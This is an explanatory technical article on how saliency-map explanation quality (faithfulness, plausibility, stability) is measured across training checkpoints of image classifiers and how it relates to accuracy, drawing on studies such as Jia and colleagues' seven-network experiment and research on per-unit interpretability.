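# Explanation quality and predictive accuracy during training, and how to choose a checkpoint when they disagree

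## What does it mean to measure explanation quality at every epoch?

Researchers in explainable machine learning try to show why a model gave a particular output. For a network that classifies images, they usually produce a heat map marking the pixels that contributed most to the answer. They mostly draw these maps from a finished network. But a network changes during training, and a map drawn after ten passes over the data can differ from one drawn after fifty, even when both versions give the same answer. It is therefore an open question whether explanations improve as predictions become more accurate, and which version of the network to keep if they don't. The answer depends on what makes one explanation better than another, and researchers measure several different properties as explanation quality.

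### Training, epochs and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights or from weights learned on another task. The training program feeds in a small batch of labelled examples, computes a loss (a number that is high when the predictions are wrong) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and most programs can save one after every epoch. In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues trained seven image classifiers for 50 epochs each, which gave them 50 versions of each network to examine.

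Researchers split their data into three sets. They use only the training set to adjust the weights, and they use the validation set to compare checkpoints. They save the test set until the end, because the checkpoint that scores best out of fifty on the validation set probably does so partly by luck. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) divided 1,200 photographs of each bird species into 1,000 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. Researchers usually keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, which may not be the last one, because a network can keep improving on its training examples by memorising them while it gets worse on new ones.

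This practice ignores explanations, and its accuracy estimates are not very precise when the validation set is small. An accuracy of 80% on 200 images has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so several neighbouring checkpoints may be effectively tied. Explanation quality could then help to choose between them.

To measure explanation quality at every epoch, a researcher fixes a set of images, computes an explanation of each image at each checkpoint, scores the explanations and averages the scores for each checkpoint. The averages form a curve that can be compared with the accuracy curve. Jia and colleagues did this and computed the correlation between the two. The procedure is simple, but each step requires a choice that is easy to overlook.

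### How explainers work

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each feature of the input (such as a pixel, a word, or a DNA letter) mattered to a prediction. An explainer is the method that computes the attribution from a model and an input. A saliency map is an attribution drawn over an image as a heat map.

The simplest explainer is the input gradient. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for one class on input $x$. The attribution of feature $i$ is the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$, often without its sign, which measures how fast the score would change if that feature changed by a tiny amount. Its weakness is saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, and the feature accounts for the whole increase, but the slope at $x=1$ is only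 0.034.

Saturation can distort a comparison of gradients across epochs. Suppose a network converts its raw score, the logit, into a probability $p$ with the sigmoid function. The slope of that function is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. As the network grows more confident, the gradients of its probabilities can therefore shrink about 25-fold even if it relies on the same pixels as before. Taking gradients of the logit instead avoids this particular effect.

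Integrated gradients deals with saturation by adding up slopes along a path. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, that stands for the absence of the features, and moves in a straight line to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example above, the integral is 0.993, which equals $f(x)-f(x')$. The attributions always sum to this difference, a property called completeness.

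Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, which produces a stack of coarse grids $A^k$. Each grid records how strongly some visual pattern is present at each location. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, forms the weighted sum $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Because the grids are coarse, the resulting map is blurry and shows regions more than individual pixels.

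SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the $d$ features, which together form the set $N$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all the orders in which features could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

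An exact computation needs $2^d$ evaluations, which is infeasible for an image, so practical versions use sampling. Gradient SHAP, for instance, averages gradients over several reference points and added noise. *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (Moshe, Fidel and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an approximation of integrated gradients.

Unlike the input gradient and Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SHAP require a choice of how to represent an absent feature, and that choice can change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature half the credit. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to $x_2$. They regard both results as valid answers to different questions. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six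 explainers on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Explanation quality therefore has to be measured with the same explainer and settings at every epoch, or changes in the method will look like changes in the network.

The explainer must also respond to changes in the network's weights, and some popular ones hardly do. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, still produced visually similar maps. A flat curve across epochs from such a method would not be evidence that the network's reasoning had settled.

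### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other, and they warn that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case because it encourages unfounded trust. Stability is a separate property, and a stable explanation changes little when the input changes slightly.

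Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so tests of faithfulness are proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. The most common proxy is the deletion test: remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. If $x_{\setminus k}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-scored features, the average fall over all $N$ steps is

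$$\mathrm{Comp}(f,x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})\big].$$

Researchers who study text classifiers call this quantity comprehensiveness, and a high value is good. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the standard version for images, which is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels removed. For this version a low value is good, because the probability should drop sharply early on.

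The test misjudges redundant evidence. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, removing the first changes nothing, so the test wrongly marks that feature as useless, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

Plausibility needs a person's judgement to compare with. Jia and colleagues asked experts to mark the pixels that belonged to kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, and for a set of bird photographs used the boxes that annotators had drawn round the birds. They turn the annotation into ones and zeros, rescale the attribution to run from 0 to 1, flatten both into lists and compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This area has a simple reading. If $R$ is the annotated region and $\bar R$ the rest of the image, then

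$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{|R|\,|\bar R|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in\bar R}\Big(\mathbf 1[\phi_i>\phi_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[\phi_i=\phi_j]\Big),$$

the probability that a random pixel inside the region has a higher score than a random pixel outside it, with ties counted as half. A perfect map gets 1 and a random one about 0.5. Its attraction is that it needs no cut-off between "highlighted" and "not highlighted". In one of their examples the AUC was 0.64, while the precision of the same map moved from 0.29 to 0.66 when the cut-off went from 0 to 0.1, and its recall fell from 0.48 to 0.11. (The deletion score in *RISE* also goes by the name AUC, but it is the area under a different curve.)

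Zhou and colleagues describe a case that illustrates the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. A network learns to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre has far more positive cases and puts a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images, so the network can do well by looking for the timestamp.

Suppose a network predicts cancer from a timestamp on the scan. The image has 10,000 pixels, of which the timestamp covers 200 and a tumour outlined by a radiologist covers another 500. A map that puts all its weight on the timestamp is faithful, and it does well in a deletion test because covering the timestamp lowers the predicted probability of cancer. Against the radiologist's outline, however, its AUC is 0.49, no better than chance. A map that highlights the tumour instead would score 1.0 but misrepresent what the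 network uses. Petsiuk and colleagues raise the same objection to box annotations. If a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, a score based on the car's box penalises the map that correctly shows the road. Agreement with people is therefore evidence only of plausibility. It may still be worth measuring, since a low score against a sound annotation can be the first hint that a network relies on something it should not. Researchers can also plant a mark like the timestamp, so that they know beforehand which pixels a successful network must use.

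For stability, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution $\Phi$ within a small radius $r$ of the input:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi,f,x,r)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\big\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\big\|.$$

In practice they estimate it from random samples of nearby inputs. Low values are better, but only up to a point, because an explainer that returned the same map for every image would have a max-sensitivity of zero. Yeh and colleagues call that optimum vacuous, and they pair the measure with one of faithfulness for this reason. (Their own is infidelity, the mean squared gap between the output change that an attribution predicts under a perturbation and the change that in fact occurs.)

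Max-sensitivity measures how much one checkpoint's explanation can change when the input changes slightly. Explanations of the same input can also change from one checkpoint to the next, which is called explanation drift. A network's maps can be stable under small input changes at every epoch and still drift, for example by gradually shifting from highlighting the tumour to highlighting the timestamp. If the validation images come from the same two hospitals, validation accuracy might rise while the maps become less plausible but remain equally faithful. Reporting only that "explanation quality" went up or down would then tell the reader almost nothing.

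### Why scores from different checkpoints are hard to compare

Even with one measure and one explainer, the scores at epoch 5 and epoch 40 may not be on the same scale. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this for comprehensiveness with two toy models, each a weighted sum of four features that all equal 1. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each model is explained by its own weights, which are the correct attribution for a weighted sum. Yet when features are deleted in order from largest weight to smallest, the output falls by an average of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second scores higher only because its weight is concentrated on fewer features.

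They found the same in real networks. Among twelve publicly available language models, all of them finished, the best score that any attribution could reach on short restaurant and shop reviews averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be excellent for the former and poor for the latter. Their remedy is to search for the lowest and highest scores possible for each model and input, and to report where the actual score falls between them:

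$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}.$$

With comprehensiveness as the measure, this correction changed the ranking of models considerably on some datasets (the rank correlation between old and new orderings ranged from 0.25 to 0.93), but mostly preserved the ranking of explainers within a model (0.81 to 0.99). Edin and colleagues consider normalisation necessary even between networks that have the same architecture and dataset and differ only in their random seed. Two checkpoints of a single run also differ only in their weights, so they very likely need it too, although the study did not follow any network through training. The obstacle is computing time, since the search took about a minute for a text of a hundred features on a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 1,000 such texts at 50 checkpoints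 would occupy the processor for nearly five weeks.

The network's confidence causes another problem. The table illustrates it with an invented example of two checkpoints of one image classifier. For each checkpoint, it gives the probability of the correct class for the whole image, after deleting the top-scored pixels, and after deleting the same number of random pixels.

| Checkpoint | Whole image | Top pixels deleted | Random pixels deleted | Raw drop | Drop beyond random |
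|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The late checkpoint's raw drop is four times as large as the early one's, but most of it comes from damage to the image in general, since the late checkpoint loses 0.35 even when the deleted pixels are chosen at random. The early checkpoint also had only 0.30 to lose. The attribution's contribution is the drop beyond random, which is 0.07 for the early checkpoint and 0.05 for the late one. This removes the late checkpoint's large advantage, but a gap of 0.02 on one image is far too small to show that the early checkpoint is better. A real comparison would average over many images and many random draws. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses the same kind of control, a random deletion matched in number.

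The area under the probability curve errs in the opposite direction. If confidence falls in a straight line as the top-ranked pixels are removed, it averages 0.25 for the early checkpoint and 0.75 for the late one. Lower is better on this version of the test, so the early checkpoint scores much better, mainly because it was less confident to begin with. Two standard forms of the deletion test can therefore show opposite trends over the same training run, so readers need to know which one a study used.

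*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton et al., 2020) tracked such scores across epochs for words that people had marked as evidence in a text, and found that the scores depended heavily on the model. It normalises them by the null difference, which is the gap between the model's output on the full input and its output on an empty one. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) applies the same idea, with a sequence of zeros as the empty input. If both invented checkpoints output 0.10 on a blank image, their null differences would be 0.20 and 0.85. As fractions of these, the raw drops would become 0.50 and 0.47, which is again nearly a tie. The method breaks down in the first epochs, when a network may respond to a blank image much as it does to a real one, making the divisor close to zero.

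Measures of stability also depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling all of a network's logits leaves its predicted classes unchanged but doubles its logit gradients, and so doubles their max-sensitivity. Researchers therefore need to rescale attributions to a common size before comparing their stability across epochs. The AUC against an annotated region isn't affected by scale, because it depends only on the ranking of pixels, but it can change with the class being explained. Early in training, the network's predicted class for an image is often wrong and changes from epoch to epoch. Unless researchers fix the class to explain, they may end up comparing an explanation of "sparrow" with a later explanation of "tern".

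### Deletion and unfamiliar inputs

The most serious objection to the deletion test still applies after subtracting the effect of random deletion. A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so the network's output may reflect the strangeness of the picture more than the loss of the deleted pixels. The holes can even add evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas "balloon". A network's sensitivity to holes can also change during training, so a trend in deletion scores might reflect that change and have little to do with the explanations.

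One response, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-scored features throughout the dataset, trains a fresh network on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random deletions. Because the fresh network is trained on data with these gaps, they are familiar to it at test time. But it is not the checkpoint under study, and repeating the process for every epoch would require many times more compute than the original training. ROAR can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues note that if the fresh network reaches the same accuracy through some other feature, an attribution that was correct for the original network fails the test. A later method, ROAD, fills the gaps with estimated values and avoids retraining.

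*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, proposes changing how the network under study is trained. It defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions, such as replacing words with a mask symbol, and sets two conditions. Agreement means that the attribution predicts the interventions' effects, so that $|\Delta\ell-\hat\Delta\ell|\le\xi$, where $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the logit, $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the change implied by the attribution scores alone, and $\xi$ is a chosen tolerance. Validity means that training covered the interventions, either because the network learned from inputs altered in that way or because its training explicitly prepared it for them. By this definition, an ordinary deletion test proves little even when it shows agreement, because it fails the validity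 condition.

Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for masking because masked text is an ordinary input for it. It is a diffusion language model, so training hides a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, and the network has to restore them. A word's attribution is the fall in the logit when a mask replaces that word. For a single word, the attribution automatically agrees with the measured effect because the two are the same quantity. Masking several words at once is a real test, because the sum of their attributions can differ from the joint effect if the words interact.

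The same idea could work for an image classifier trained on pictures with random patches missing, if the deletion test uses the same kind of patch. Differences in confidence between checkpoints would still need correcting, and a network in its first epoch has been trained on few masked inputs, so the test would become valid only gradually. This approach can't help with existing checkpoints of a classifier trained only on whole pictures, because they fail the condition at every epoch. For those, comparison with random deletions of equal size remains the partial check that needs the least computation.

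## Does explanation quality rise with accuracy as a network trains?

Jia and colleagues tested this question most directly by measuring accuracy and explanation quality after every epoch. The two rose together in all their runs, so they argued for choosing checkpoints by a weighted sum of both. But they measured explanation quality by plausibility, and a correlation over a whole run can be high even when explanations get worse in the later epochs. Other researchers have tracked individual units inside networks during training. Their results suggest a fast gain at the very start, followed in most networks by a slow decline.

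### Fifty epochs of seven networks

Jia and colleagues trained seven standard convolutional networks (AlexNet, DenseNet, Inception-V3, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, SqueezeNet and VGG-11) on two datasets. CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about half the photographs set aside for testing. The Kahikatea dataset, which they published with the paper, has 534 images, including 108 for testing, and the task is to tell whether a kahikatea tree is present.

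Their four explainers were Saliency (the input gradient), Gradient SHAP, BackPropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. BackPropagation appears to be guided backpropagation, judging by the paper they cite for it. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided-backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. A checkpoint's quality score is the average AUC of its maps over the test images.

For each run they computed the Pearson correlation between the 50 accuracies $a_t$ and the 50 quality scores $q_t$:

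$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(q_t-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (q_t-\bar q)^2}} .$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the two series lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they lie on a falling straight line. The table gives the median and range over the seven networks.

| Explainer | Birds: median | Birds: range | Trees: median | Trees: range |
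|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.840 | 0.507 to 0.921 | 0.478 | 0.358 to 0.510 |
| Input gradient | 0.842 | 0.211 to 0.970 | 0.499 | 0.475 to 0.663 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.827 | 0.585 to 0.974 | 0.550 | 0.391 to 0.780 |
| BackPropagation | 0.872 | 0.637 to 0.954 | 0.576 | 0.394 to 0.801 |

All 56 correlations between explanation quality and accuracy are positive, and all the correlations between quality and loss are negative. The 56 correlations come from 14 training runs, each evaluated with four explainers, so they are not independent.

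The values for the trees may be lower simply because there are only 108 test images. Each image changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, so the accuracy curve is jagged. Another possible reason is that guessing gets about half the answers right in a balanced two-class task, which leaves accuracy less room to rise.

The lowest value in the table, 0.211 for ResNet-18 with the input gradient, is probably an error. The same quality scores correlate with the network's loss at −0.952, which is one of the strongest relations in the study. Three series constrain one another: if $r_{qa}$ and $r_{ql}$ are the correlations of quality with accuracy and with loss, the correlation between accuracy and loss must lie within

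$$r_{qa}\,r_{ql}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{qa}^2)(1-r_{ql}^2)} .$$

This gives a range from −0.50 to 0.10 for the input gradient and from −1.00 to −0.70 for BackPropagation on the same network (0.920 and −0.923). The run has only one accuracy series and one loss series, so at least one pair of figures must be wrong. Without the suspect value, the lowest correlation on the birds is 0.507.

A correlation also doesn't show how large a change is. An AUC that rises from 0.50 to 0.52 can correlate with accuracy as strongly as one that rises from 0.50 to 0.70. The scores after training were modest, especially on the tree images, where they ranged from 0.470 to 0.631. AlexNet classified 92.6% of the tree images correctly, but its BackPropagation maps scored 0.470, slightly worse than random maps would.

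### Comparisons of finished networks

Jia and colleagues also compared the seven networks after training. This comparison addresses the separate question of whether a more accurate network has better explanations than a less accurate one of another design. The results for the birds were as follows.

| Network | Accuracy | Guided Grad-CAM | Input gradient | Gradient SHAP | BackPropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
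| Inception-V3 | 0.765 | 0.662 | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.661 |
| DenseNet | 0.764 | 0.649 | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.758 | 0.681 | 0.687 | 0.637 | 0.687 |
| VGG-11 | 0.717 | 0.526 | 0.522 | 0.650 | 0.591 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.705 | 0.622 | 0.681 | 0.644 | 0.657 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.614 | 0.678 | 0.643 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| AlexNet | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.507 | 0.622 | 0.521 |

Inception-V3 was the most accurate network, but ResNet-50 had better explanations under all four explainers. Jia and colleagues conclude that selecting models on accuracy alone may be unwise. However, the two networks differ in accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 40 photographs. SqueezeNet and VGG-11 are a stronger example, because SqueezeNet was ten points less accurate than VGG-11, yet its explanations scored higher under three of the four explainers, by between 0.085 and 0.152.

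Across the seven networks, correlations between accuracy and explanation quality ranged from 0.516 to 0.747 on the birds and from 0.669 to 0.787 on the trees. Jia and colleagues call the relationship strong, but only one of the eight correlations exceeds about 0.75, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level with seven data points.

On the birds, the correlation also depends almost entirely on AlexNet, which was the least accurate network by 12 points and had the lowest score under every explainer. Among the other six networks, accuracy hardly predicts the quality of the maps. The correlations for those six, recomputed from the table, are −0.03 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.13 for the input gradient, about −0.5 for Gradient SHAP and 0.15 for BackPropagation.

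*To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (2020) found the same thing in language. It compared finished models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and measured how well the importance of words to each model agreed with human explanations. On examples that experts annotated, this agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.42, but the correlation fell to −0.04 without the bag-of-words models, which ignore word order and were outliers. On HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words, the correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.30.

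*Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) trains the same configuration 100 times, so the networks differ only through chance and differences in design don't affect the comparison. The networks classify sets of items, and their attention weights serve as the explanation by marking the items that mattered. Validation accuracy correlated only mildly with the quality of these explanations, and high accuracy was a poor indicator of good ones. When every repetition reaches 100% accuracy, accuracy can't be used to tell good explanations from bad ones.

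Explanation quality does seem to rise with accuracy when the differences in accuracy are large. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) varied the settings and the amount of training data to produce finished models with a wide range of accuracies. It then measured how well the direction SHAP gave for each feature's effect agreed with the direction in the process that generated the data. An increase of 0.05 in test accuracy was associated with an average increase of 0.104 in this agreement. The paper's explanation is that no explainer can recover a real pattern from a model that hasn't learned it. Agreement with the data-generating process is different from faithfulness to the model, since a perfectly faithful explanation of a poor model would score badly on it.

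Most of these findings are consistent with the idea that very inaccurate models have poor explanations, but that above some level of accuracy, explanation quality is only weakly related to accuracy. A training run passes through both ranges, so explanation quality and accuracy can be highly correlated over the whole run even if they are no longer related by the time anyone would consider keeping a checkpoint.

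### What a correlation over a whole run can hide

The following run is invented. Its explanation quality is an AUC like the one that Jia and colleagues used.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Explanation quality | Change in accuracy | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | | |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.64 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.62 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

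The means are 0.582 and 0.604. The numerator of the correlation is 0.0556, the two sums of squares are 0.2265 and 0.0155, and $r=0.0556/\sqrt{0.2265\times0.0155}\approx0.94$. The correlation is high because epoch 1 is far below average on both measures and contributes over 70% of the numerator. Yet quality peaks at epoch 3 and accuracy at epoch 5. Keeping the most accurate checkpoint means accepting explanation quality 0.04 below its peak, while the checkpoint with the best explanations is 0.06 less accurate. A similar early peak occurs in research on locating objects with saliency maps.

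Two curves that both rise and then level off will usually correlate, even if they are otherwise unconnected. Suppose accuracy follows $1-e^{-t/5}$ over 50 epochs and quality follows $1-e^{-t/15}$, so that quality takes three times as long to level off. Their correlation is 0.90, higher than the median for any of the four explainers on the birds. The correlations Jia and colleagues found are therefore no stronger than one would expect if each quantity improved at its own pace.

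They do not say whether their networks started from random weights or from weights learned on another dataset. The starting weights affect how good the first maps were, but accuracy starts low either way because the network has not yet been trained to name these 200 birds. They stopped at 50 epochs because performance was stable after that, so their runs end at about the stage where choosing between checkpoints becomes difficult.

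The definition of an explanation could also produce a correlation between explanation quality and accuracy by itself. Each map explains the network's own prediction, so early in training many maps explain wrong answers. If maps of correct predictions always scored 0.66 and maps of wrong ones always scored 0.56, the average score would be $0.56+0.10\times\text{accuracy}$. This average would correlate perfectly with accuracy even if neither kind of map improved. Researchers could check for this by reporting the scores for correct and wrong predictions separately.

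A better test would use only the late epochs, such as those where accuracy is within a few points of its maximum. In the last three epochs of the invented run, the correlation is −0.93. Three checkpoints are too few to prove anything, but a longer run would supply dozens.

Another option is to compare the changes between epochs, a standard way to remove a shared trend. But the changes in the table correlate at 0.99, even higher than the levels, because both series change a lot at first and little later. The signs of the changes are more informative than this correlation. Accuracy and quality move in the same direction in the first two steps and in opposite directions in the last two.

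Late in training the real differences are small, so random error makes up more of each change. Both tests therefore need a large test set and several runs with different random seeds to tell a real decline from noise.

Some studies of text models measure explanation drift, which is how much attributions change during training. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) computes attributions for the same probe examples after every epoch and rescales each attribution so that the absolute scores of its words sum to one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares attributions at twelve checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a language model, on tasks that an early checkpoint had failed. The attributions shifted most during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers, and less during the later reinforcement learning stage. This pattern is consistent with most of the change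 happening early in training, but it doesn't show whether the attributions got better.

### How much plausibility can reveal

Even a well-designed correlation would measure only how closely explanations match people's annotations, and they can match when the network hasn't learned the task. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels. The network classified digits no better than chance, yet many explainers produced sensible-looking maps of a zero. A map can follow a digit's strokes simply because the image contains nothing else. The same may be partly true of maps for an image of a bird against a clear sky.

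Researchers can also deliberately change how closely a network's explanations match people's outlines of the object. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) describes a way to fine-tune a network for a closer match, using a loss that also limits any change in performance. Inverting the outlines pushes the explanations away from the object instead. If networks of similar accuracy can differ this much in plausibility, the link between accuracy and plausibility in ordinary training depends on the data and the training method, and could be absent elsewhere.

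A rise in plausibility is still informative, since a network that learns to recognise birds by their plumage should come to highlight birds. But Jia and colleagues' results support only the conclusion that, over a whole run, maps agree better with annotated regions as accuracy rises. They did not run a deletion test, so their results don't show whether the maps also become more faithful.

### Individual units during training

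An attribution explains one prediction. Researchers can also examine a network's units (single neurons or single channels of a convolutional layer) and ask whether people can tell what each one responds to. Several groups have measured this over training, in some runs for much longer than 50 epochs.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$ they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions. They mark the region $M_k$ above that level in each image and compare it with the labelled region $L_c$ of a concept $c$:

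$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum|M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum|M_k\cup L_c|},$$

where the sums run over the images. A unit counts as a detector of the concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04, and the score of a layer is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

Bau and colleagues followed the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet as it learned to classify scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Training lasted 2.4 million iterations of 256 images each, or about 256 epochs on a training set of 2.4 million images. Units that detect objects and parts began to appear at about 10,000 iterations, around the end of the first epoch. The researchers found no sign that units went through a stage of detecting textures or materials before they detected objects.

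Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, do without a list of concepts. Their score automates a test for people. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit ($E^+$) and nine that activate it weakly ($E^-$), and then has to say which of two new images, $q^+$ and $q^-$, activates it more. In the automated version a program compares the images. If $s(q,E)$ is the average visual similarity of image $q$ to the set $E$, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

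$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human results. The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks, and 0.5 is chance level. Across units it correlated with human scores at 0.80, close to the ceiling of 0.82 that they estimated from the noise in the human answers.

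They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and computed the interpretability score after each of 100 epochs. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. In the first epoch the score jumped to about 0.93, mainly because units in the later layers became easier to interpret. It then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept rising. This result comes from one run of one network design.

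Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that a network first learns simple detectors that help a little, such as one for blue, which makes a fish more likely, and later replaces them with more complex detectors that are harder to describe. Images that activate the units with the largest declines fit this idea, but Zimmermann and colleagues say they have no definite answer. Bau and colleagues found no units changing from one category to another, which is some evidence against the idea. However, they studied only one layer of an older network, and their method would miss a change towards a concept not on their list.

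Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, trained four networks on a small subset of ImageNet, with a planned length of 400 epochs. They used another vision model to turn the 50 images that most activate each unit into vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$. The unit's clarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors:

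$$\text{clarity}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}.$$

It is high when the images have an obvious common theme. Redundancy is the average similarity between each unit's concept and the most similar concept among the other units in the layer. The table shows the first and last reported values as percentages.

| Network | Epochs | Clarity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
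| ResNet-34 | 39 to 399 | 45.7 to 43.3 | 85.3 to 82.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 39 to 199 | 51.2 to 46.6 | 91.6 to 88.4 |
| VGG-13 | 39 to 399 | 42.2 to 42.7 | 82.8 to 81.3 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 39 to 399 | 36.4 to 33.8 | 82.0 to 76.7 |

Clarity fell in three of the networks, whose units became harder to describe, and was nearly flat in the fourth. Redundancy fell in all four, meaning that units duplicated one another less. Most of the change came in the first 100 epochs. In at least one network, the decline was small compared with the fluctuations. The clarity of ResNet-50 dropped to 43.5 at epoch 79 and was back at 47.3 at epoch 119. Dreyer and colleagues do not report accuracy for each epoch, so readers cannot tell from their table how clarity and accuracy moved together. Their first checkpoint also comes too late to show a jump like the one Zimmermann and colleagues saw in the first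 epoch.

Comparisons of finished models are again less consistent. Zimmermann and colleagues scored 835 vision models and found a correlation of about −0.5 between ImageNet accuracy and average interpretability. An earlier study with human participants, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), found that larger models or datasets did not improve interpretability.

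However, Dreyer and colleagues found clearer units in a more extensively trained, more accurate version of ResNet-50 than in the standard one, which is the opposite of the trend within their own training runs. They suggest that the networks in those runs may have overfitted the small dataset. The two ResNet-50 versions also had different training recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer training.

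Bau and colleagues also found a positive correlation between the number of object detectors in a network and its accuracy. But they measured accuracy on a new task, recognising human actions, and the networks formed two clusters, those trained with human labels and those trained without. The difference between the clusters could produce this correlation even if there were none within either. In the same paper, adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, raised AlexNet's accuracy on scenes from 50.0% to 50.5% but made its units much less interpretable.

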